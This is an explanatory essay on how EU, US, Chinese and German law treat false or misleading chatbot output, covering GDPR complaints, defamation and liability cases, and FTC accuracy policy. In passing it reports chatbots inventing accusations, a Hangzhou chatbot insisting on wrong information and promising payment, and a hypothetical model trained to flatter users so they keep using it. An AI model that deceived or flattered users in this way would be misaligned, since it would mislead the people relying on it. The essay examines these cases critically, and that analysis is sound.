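The GDPR's accuracy rule covers false statements about identifiable people whatever the level of risk. Under Article 16, people can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Correcting a language model is difficult because it has no record of a person that an employee could open and edit.

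The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has tested the right in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, was for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Birthdays are the kind of arbitrary fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block information about the person but not the birthday alone. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for European users. The Irish authority received the complaint in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that it was still working on it.

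Noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the man ChatGPT had described as the murderer of his children. The invented story included a 21-year prison sentence, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the story and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story, but Noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model and that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse a company from the duty to be accurate.

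The two complaints need different remedies. Holmen mainly needs ChatGPT to stop repeating a made-up claim, so a reliable filter would give him most of what he wants. A filter that hides everything about the public figure would stop the false birthday but also remove true information that the public may want. As Li and colleagues argue, a right to correction therefore suits a database better than a model. Search tools make correction more practical because a company can connect the model to a correct record, though it would still have to make sure the model uses that record.

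### Search engines, platforms and products

The Digital Services Act mainly regulates companies that store, distribute or help people find other people's content. The largest platforms and search engines, including Google's, have to assess and reduce systemic risks to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. That assessment can include a search engine's AI summaries. It is less clear how the Act applies to standalone chatbots, because they write their own text. The Act sets no standard of truth for individual answers, and false statements are illegal only if another law makes them so.

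The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But it may not cover injuries caused by a wrong answer, because its introductory text says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples.

The Court of Justice had already made this distinction under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper told readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the Court decided that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

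The directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is defective. The dose is information, like the horseradish tip, but a lawyer could argue that the software has malfunctioned because its purpose is to answer questions, much as a navigation system malfunctions when it directs a driver into a river. The directive wouldn't help Holmen in any case, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to a reputation.

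### Do these laws equate trustworthiness with accuracy?

The AI Act requires more than accuracy from high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires human oversight and specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the danger behind the accuracy paradox. Article 15, which contains the accuracy rule, also requires consistent performance over a system's whole life. Li and colleagues argue that the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act all treat accuracy as the mark of a trustworthy system. Articles 13 and 14 don't support their further claim that the AI Act treats accuracy as a sufficient safeguard and excludes other important values, and Article 15 counts against their claim that the Act ignores the way accuracy can decline.

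They are more convincing when they say that the Act regulates accuracy in too few places. But this complaint is hard to reconcile with their main one, because a law that doesn't require ordinary chatbots to be accurate can't be relying too heavily on their accuracy. Companies might still pursue high accuracy scores, but not because of Article 15.

The GDPR requires fairness and transparency as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues worry about statements that are harmful but not false, and they consider the fairness principle too vague to address them. They overlook the second half of Article 16. The first half lets people have inaccurate data corrected, and the second lets them have incomplete data completed. Suppose a chatbot correctly states that a patient sued a surgeon but omits that the court dismissed the case. The surgeon could argue that the statement is incomplete. Regulators would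 have to decide how far this right extends to a chatbot's answers.

A better objection is that the GDPR protects individuals. When a model repeats a stereotype about a nationality, or gives a million people the same one-sided account of a tax, nobody can point to an error in their own data. The separate right not to be subject to automated decisions doesn't help either, because it concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a chatbot that shapes opinions doesn't decide anything.

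The case against the Digital Services Act depends partly on an ambiguity in the word "accuracy". Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of accuracy for the automated tools they use to moderate content. These indicators show how often a filter was right to remove a post, so a platform could report an excellent figure while its chatbot gave terrible answers. Li and colleagues accept that the Act's risk assessments, which aren't limited to false content, are a good starting point.

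These laws therefore leave large gaps, as Li and colleagues say. The gaps come from limits on who can complain, how serious the harm must be and which uses count as risky, not from mistaking accuracy for trustworthiness. In their working paper comparing the EU with the United States, Li and colleagues describe American law as a patchwork of consumer, competition and sector-specific rules. Courts there, and increasingly in Europe, have had to work out how existing law applies to false AI-generated answers.

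### Who has won in court?

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Its summary included the false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, as Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. Riehl had access to the real complaint, soon found that the accusation was invented and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

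A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for three separate reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about errors and told him it couldn't open the link, and he hadn't believed the claim.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The company had worked to reduce false outputs and warned users about them, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently.
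- Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar result. According to Cai, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted that the information was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. The student sued for compensation. The court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and nobody at the company had made the offer. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault, because the company had warned users about the system's limitations and taken steps against hallucination. The student also hadn't shown any actual harm.

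This fits the wording of China's national rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A draft had required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version requires companies to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, so a company can comply even if its model occasionally produces a falsehood. Li and colleagues fear that accuracy rules will push models towards officially acceptable opinion, but China demands this openly in a separate clause of the same article, which requires content to uphold "core socialist values".

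Air Canada lost a case that looks much like the student's. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the Canadian tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also said that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.

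Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and lost money, while the student had lost nothing. Moffatt's chatbot was also describing the airline's own fares, and an airline's chatbot speaks for the airline when it does that. Butlin and Viebahn call this proxy assertion. Nobody would expect a general chatbot to be authorised to promise its owner's money if it was wrong about the location of a campus.

### The German decisions against Google

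German courts have been much less forgiving. In May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) considered claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The claims were that the companies lured customers into "subscription traps", demanded payment twice and changed names to avoid identification. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* explains that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious. One summary began by confirming that one of the publishers was "known for dubious business practices".

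German law had long treated search engines as intermediaries that merely point to other people's statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court refused to treat AI Overviews the same way. The summaries were newly worded, they included claims that none of the sources contained, and the publishers would otherwise have had no remedy. The last reason is persuasive, because when an accusation appears on no website, there is no website owner to sue.

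The court banned Google from repeating the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it rejected part of the publishers' application. It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The decision is interim, and Security Management's *Incorrect AI liability* reports that Google plans to appeal.

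A court in Aachen later reached the same result on a different legal basis. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a doctor who learned in August that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in its own words, linked him with a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes. All of these concerned another former professor. He complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would do nothing. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help. The Aachen court banned the false answers, but treated Google as a *Störer*, someone who contributes to a violation and can be liable for failing to stop it, usually after a warning. The Munich court had treated Google as directly responsible for its own statement.

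Under the Munich approach, Google violates a person's rights as soon as it shows a new false answer about them. Under the Aachen approach, the person would normally have to find and report the answer first, which is hard when a chatbot may word its reply differently for every user. A Hamburg court has also held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026).

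| Case | Claimant wanted | Fault | Warnings to users | Harm | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | Damages | Required, not shown | Helped the company | None shown | OpenAI |
| Hangzhou | Compensation | Required, not shown | Helped the company | None shown | The chatbot's operator |
| Moffatt | Compensation | Carelessness shown | Correct page elsewhere didn't help | Lost money | The customer |
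| Munich | A ban | Not required | Users' ability to check didn't help | False claims about a business | The publishers, for now |
| Aachen | A ban | Failure to act after notice | Didn't prevent a ban | False claims about a person | The doctor |

The claimants who wanted money had to show both fault and harm, and the mistake Walters sued over had fooled nobody. The publishers only wanted Google to stop showing false accusations that customers might still read. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that German law gives a company the right to demand this of anyone who spreads false factual claims about it. The courts in Georgia and Munich may therefore disagree less than their results suggest.

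The courts disagree about warnings. The Georgia court asked what the reader would believe, so it mattered that ChatGPT had shown Riehl a warning that it could be wrong. That reasoning was sound for a journalist who had the original document, but it would be much less reasonable for ordinary users, given how often Shaw and Nave's participants adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. A warning also does little for the person the statement is about. A patient who reads that a surgeon has a criminal conviction may choose another surgeon even if the page includes a warning that AI can make mistakes.

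### When the statement is true

All the statements in these cases were false, so the judgments offer little guidance on true statements that mislead. An EU law that Li and colleagues leave out of their comparison covers some of these. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses from deceiving consumers, even with factually correct information, if this is likely to lead them to a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. It also forbids businesses from leaving out information that consumers need for such a decision, or hiding a commercial purpose. The European Commission uses the directive as a guide to the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and notes that the Court of Justice has accepted that accurate information can mislead.

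ChatGPT reportedly suggested a nutrition programme to a user who was discussing sushi. If a company had paid for that suggestion, hiding the payment would probably breach the directive, even if everything ChatGPT said about the programme was true. The directive could also apply to an online pharmacy whose chatbot told the pregnant woman that trials had found no harm but left out the danger of combining the drug with her blood-pressure medicine. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot that gave her the same answer but wasn't selling anything.

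## Should the law require AI systems to tell the truth?

Existing law doesn't cover many false or misleading answers, so several academics want new duties for the companies that make chatbots. The United States government has instead tried to use an old rule against deceiving consumers to stop companies from secretly making their models less accurate.

### A duty to avoid careless speech

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a duty to limit "careless speech", their term for confident output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because it can convince experts as well as ordinary readers. One slightly lopsided summary of a war may harm nobody, but Wachter and colleagues expect public knowledge to become less accurate and less varied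 if millions of people read similar summaries for years.

They searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth and found few. Most bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and many are too vague to enforce. The most promising precedent they found was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. German courts have since ruled similarly on AI-written search summaries. But those cases all had a claimant whose reputation had been damaged, while a one-sided summary of a war has no obvious victim who could sue.

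The proposed duty would require companies that provide general-purpose language models to use open, democratic processes to align the models with ground truth and design them to draw on plural and representative sources. Wachter and colleagues think neither disclaimers nor more training data would be enough. Users easily miss disclaimers, and more data can make a model sound more convincing without making it more reliable. They have more confidence in carefully curated data, long-term feedback from experts, and audits.

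This duty would cover the reply that told the pregnant woman about the drug trials but not about her blood-pressure medicine. A breach is harder to define. If the harm comes from millions of small distortions, a regulator can't prove much from a single answer, so it would probably have to check whether the company had taken reasonable steps, as a food inspector checks a kitchen without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

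The role of democracy also needs limits. Wachter and colleagues complain that developers have reduced truth to agreement with a "ground truth", yet the duty they propose relies on one too. Public participation could improve that ground truth by showing whose experience the sources leave out, but it can't establish whether a drug is safe. On a question such as whether a tax is fair, a majority could use the process to make its own opinion the official one. Requiring diverse sources protects against this, but could produce false balance on settled questions.

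### A standard for negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a narrower rule against negligent falsehoods. It would judge an AI system against others of its time, much as courts judge doctors by what a competent doctor would have known. If the ferry company that moved its last departure from 18:40 to 19:00 posted the change online, and most current chatbots would find it, then one that still gives 18:40 has probably been negligent. A chatbot from 2021 that couldn't search the web would not have been negligent.

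The rule would judge what a system said rather than the consequences, because tracing harm back to a statement is expensive and people who have been deceived often don't know it. Adjudication bodies would decide challenges to particular statements, and certification bodies would test whether whole systems were reliably truthful. Either industry or the state could run these bodies, which could raise the minimum standard as systems improved.

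Evans and colleagues see two reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard than people. First, two of the usual checks on human lying don't work well for chatbots. The law often punishes people for intending to deceive, and companies restrain their staff partly because employees can be personally liable. Second, high standards may have fewer drawbacks for machines, because testers can check their statements automatically and a machine's freedom to lie seems less worth protecting than a person's.

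This standard's main advantage is that a company could find out in advance whether it was complying. Its main gap is that it covers only false statements, so the reply about the drug trials would pass. It could also excuse a mistake that every system makes. If all current models repeated the same myth, it would be hard to show that any of them should have avoided it.

Evans and colleagues themselves worry most about who would control the adjudicators. A government could use them for propaganda or censorship, or an honest body could become so attached to its past rulings that it stopped correcting them. To reduce these risks, they want adjudicators to avoid relying heavily on precedent and to penalise only egregious falsehoods. AI systems should remain free to suggest unorthodox theories, provided they don't present these as established fact.

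Li, Yi and Chen want regulators to move away from accuracy as the main goal. They call for rules that make systems communicate uncertainty, draw on a range of sources and avoid manipulating their users. Such rules would cover many answers that a rule against falsehoods misses, such as flattery or a one-sided summary. But regulators would still have to turn these aims into tests. Calibration scores could serve for uncertainty, but a test for manipulation would have to distinguish it from legitimate persuasion.

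### "Truthful outputs" in American policy

The US government, by contrast, is concerned that companies, or the states that regulate them, are making models less truthful for ideological reasons.

The US government began with its own purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The order's truth-seeking principle requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's outputs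 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that rejects these terms can decline to sell to the government, though that may be expensive.

Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, as a law that might force models to produce false results. According to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the FTC had 90 days to provide this explanation, until March 2026.

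The FTC addressed this question in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 1 July. The agency's two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, had voted for it. The public could comment until 31 July. By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn the statement, so it remains a proposal. Even in a final version, the FTC would only be telling companies how it intends to use a power it already has, without creating new legal obligations.

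### How the FTC reasons from accuracy to deception

That power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the 1980s, the FTC has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that this covers implied claims and half-truths as well as plain lies. The FTC's argument can be set out in five steps:

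1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the output that best serves the user's aims, within technical limits.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect these systems to try to be truthful and accurate.
3. A company that steers its system towards an aim users didn't request and wouldn't expect, without telling them, breaks that expectation.
4. This can be deceptive under Section 5.
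5. A company can't defend itself by saying that it was complying with state law. If a state law requires a company to deceive consumers, federal law overrides it.

The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception of this kind, because they result from technical limits rather than a hidden aim. A company could still face legal trouble for lying about how often they happen.

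For the first two steps, the FTC relies largely on AI companies' advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also cites a figure, taken from a Forbes column about Anthropic research, that over 90% of users don't check AI outputs. That is evidence of how much people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they think the systems are trying to do, because people may also skip checking when it is tedious.

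A company may give its model aims besides accuracy if it says so clearly. The FTC doubts that a sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, would be enough. The more a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure must be. It is unclear whether the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave would be sufficient. Both are public and describe such aims, but most users have probably never read them.

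The fifth step is mainly about Colorado, which replaced its original Act in May 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks it still raises many of the same concerns, because an AI company could be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use its product. To protect itself, the company might quietly alter accurate outputs to produce more even results across racial or other groups.

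### The case for the proposal

The basic principle is hard to fault. If a company advertises a system as the best available source of answers and secretly trains it to promote a cause, its customers aren't getting what they paid for. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, agrees it is settled law that Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI products. The FTC has already acted against several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer".

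The proposal also lets companies build models with any outlook, so a company could sell a conservative, socialist or religious chatbot if customers knew what they were buying. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* compares it to proposals for social media that would let platforms set their own moderation rules as long as they published the rules and applied them consistently.

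Another argument for the theory is that it could apply to true statements. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it as covering undisclosed ideological "or other" objectives. If a nutrition company had secretly paid for ChatGPT to recommend its programme to the user who was discussing sushi, that would be an undisclosed objective even if the recommendation was accurate. The same might be true of a model that a company had deliberately trained to flatter people so that they would keep using it, and a rule against false statements would cover neither case.

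These examples also show that the FTC's emphasis is selective. The agency mentions changing outputs in response to political pressure as a possible problem. A company that adjusted its public chatbot to win federal contracts, without telling users, would seem to fall under the same theory. If the FTC applied its rule only to steering that the administration dislikes, the rule would be hard to defend as consumer protection.

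### Free speech and federal power

Many of the published objections concern the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to control speech. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, objects to the proposal on these grounds, as does the digital-rights group EFF. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) says that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Critics can argue that choosing what a model says about history or politics is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of stories.

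Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it would be punishing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, rather than the outputs themselves. Whether that reply works depends on how the FTC proves its case. Suppose a company advertises "accurate answers" and the FTC accuses it of distorting the history of slavery. If the evidence is a memo telling staff to make the model deny a documented massacre while the advertising stays the same, a court can find deception without much trouble. If the only evidence is that officials find the model's answers slanted, a court would have to decide which account of slavery is accurate, which is what EFF fears.

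Vagueness makes the second kind of case more likely. The FTC hasn't clearly defined terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives", or said where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) raised concerns about vagueness, free speech and the limits of the FTC's authority in their joint comment. A company that can't tell what the policy forbids may avoid lawful answers that officials might dislike, including some of the accurate answers the policy is meant to protect.

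Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC hasn't identified any consumer whom such steering has deceived. This weakens the case for a special policy, but it doesn't defeat the legal theory, because a practice only has to be likely to mislead. The article compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

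A group of State Attorneys General (2026), who enforce consumer-protection law in their states, dispute the claim that federal law would override state law. They share the FTC's concern about accuracy but urge it not to adopt the statement, which they say is wrong about how state and federal consumer law fit together. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that overriding state law should be done through legislation.

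The FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law, so the FTC would have to show an implied conflict. It could argue either that a company can't obey both laws or that the state law gets in the way of the federal one. No court has ruled on the question. The first argument would be difficult to make, because a company could probably obey both laws by reducing discrimination and telling its customers how it had done so. The FTC might do better with the second, by arguing that Colorado's law pushes companies into changes that are too complicated to disclose properly.

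### Is there an unsteered answer?

Some of the dispute is about what counts as an accurate output. The State Attorneys General say the FTC's proposal wrongly assumes that AI outputs are "inherently neutral and reliable". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

No language model has a neutral answer that exists apart from its training. Post-training rewards some answers over others, so every answer from a finished chatbot is steered. Steering often makes answers more accurate, as when developers train a model to reject the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

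But the FTC can show that a company distorted a fact by comparing the model's answer with the world, so it doesn't need an unsteered answer. If a developer trained a model to add 20 metres to a tower's height to please the mayor, that would be a distortion whatever the model said before the training. The criticism therefore doesn't affect the clearest cases.

The problem is much more serious when an answer depends on which facts to include. Suppose a user asks for a short history of a country estate, and the model mentions the enslaved people whose labour paid for it. The developer may have trained the model to include such facts because earlier histories left them out. Everything in the answer is true, but accuracy alone doesn't determine which facts belong in a short history, and leaving these out would also be a choice. The FTC's example of correcting "historical injustices" sounds like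 a warning against inventing facts, but an official could use the same words against this answer.

People also use "bias" to mean different things, so they disagree about whether correcting it reduces accuracy. If a system underestimates one group's abilities, removing the bias corrects an error. But if it predicts equally well for everyone and approves fewer people from one group, forcing equal approval rates could introduce errors. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That claim would certainly be false, but Arnold & Porter's account suggests the FTC made a narrower one, about changes that take a system away from the aims its users expect.

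### A lending score under each standard

A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one protected group more than others. A hypothetical lending score shows how both kinds of correction can work. Suppose an AI score predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply. If they all received loans, 70 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. The original score relies on borrowing history, and many people in group B have little because they have always rented and never had a mortgage.

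The developer first tries adding rent payments to the data. It then also removes the length of an applicant's borrowing history, which helps predict repayment but counts against group B.

| Version | Approved in A | Approved in B | Correct decisions | Approved loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 40 | 79% | 90% |
| Rent payments added | 70 | 58 | 86% | 90% |
| Length of history also removed | 68 | 64 | 84% | 87% |

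Adding rent payments makes the results more equal and the score more accurate. Removing the length of borrowing history makes the results even more equal but the score somewhat less accurate. The final version still makes more correct decisions than the original.

A real lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so it has only the figures in the last column, where the original looks as good as the version with rent payments. The lender's records don't show the original's worst mistakes, its wrongful rejections of 24 people in group B. A company that judged accuracy by those records could sincerely believe that correcting for bias had achieved nothing or done harm.

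The proposed standards treat the three versions very differently.

| Standard | What the provider must do | Who judges | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless speech (Wachter and colleagues) | Limit subtle errors and bias, and use plural, representative sources | Probably a regulator, with public involvement in setting the standard | Probably a failure to take such steps |
| Negligent falsehood (Evans and colleagues) | Avoid statements that current systems should recognise as too likely to be false | Adjudication and certification bodies | The statement itself, whether or not it did harm |
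| Li, Yi and Chen's proposal | Communicate uncertainty, use plural sources and resist manipulation | Regulators | Depends on how regulators write the rules |
| Federal procurement order | Supply truthful and ideologically neutral language models | The agency buying the model | Breaking these principles |
| FTC proposal | Pursue the aims users expect, or clearly disclose others | The FTC and the courts | Undisclosed steering that is likely to mislead consumers |

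The original score is the most likely to fail the negligent-falsehood standard. It predicts that 60 people in group B won't repay, and it is wrong about 24 of them, or 40%. Adding rent payments cuts that to 8 out of 42, or 19%. If competing systems already used rent payments, an adjudicator could reasonably say that the developer should have known the original score's predictions were too likely to be wrong. The version without the length of borrowing history would probably pass, as long as the developer reported its real estimates. A developer who calculated that someone had a 60% chance of repaying but reported 75% to make the groups look equal would be stating a falsehood, even if the motive was good.

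The duty to limit careless speech covers language models, so it would not apply to a bare number, but it would apply to a chatbot that explained the decision. Telling a rejected applicant "your finances show that you are unlikely to repay" would be careless if the system had hardly any information about them. The demand for representative sources would also be a reason to add rent payments. Li, Yi and Chen's approach would also support this, and would require the score to include an indication of its uncertainty for applicants with short histories. It might also stop a chatbot from pushing rejected applicants towards a more expensive loan. None of this settles whether the extra equality from removing the length of borrowing history justifies losing two percentage points of accuracy, which is a question about fairness.

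The procurement order wouldn't apply to a private lender's score. But an agency that bought a language model to assess loan applications might object if the developer had adjusted it to equalise results between groups, unless the agency could easily see the adjustment.

Under the FTC's proposal, the original score would probably be lawful, because its errors come from limited data and not from a hidden aim. The version with rent payments would be safe too, since it serves the lender's aim better. But if the developer advertised the version without the length of borrowing history as the most accurate score available, and didn't mention that it had given up some accuracy to reduce disparate impact, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC could therefore act against a score that is right 84% of the time while leaving alone one that is right 79%.

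Deception law is meant to punish broken promises, not poor products, so a policy against suppressing accuracy wouldn't necessarily make anything more accurate. It could even discourage useful corrections. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that many financial institutions have been building controls to detect and reduce disparate impact, and that the FTC's scepticism about laws requiring this raises questions for them. A cautious developer might drop all such controls, including those that would have led it to add rent payments.

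The developer could avoid most of the legal risk by telling lenders what it had removed, why, and how much less accurate the score had become. Lenders, who must obey discrimination law themselves, might prefer that version. It is less clear whether a general notice that the score "complies with anti-discrimination law" would satisfy the FTC, or whether the developer would also have to make sure loan applicants saw the explanation.
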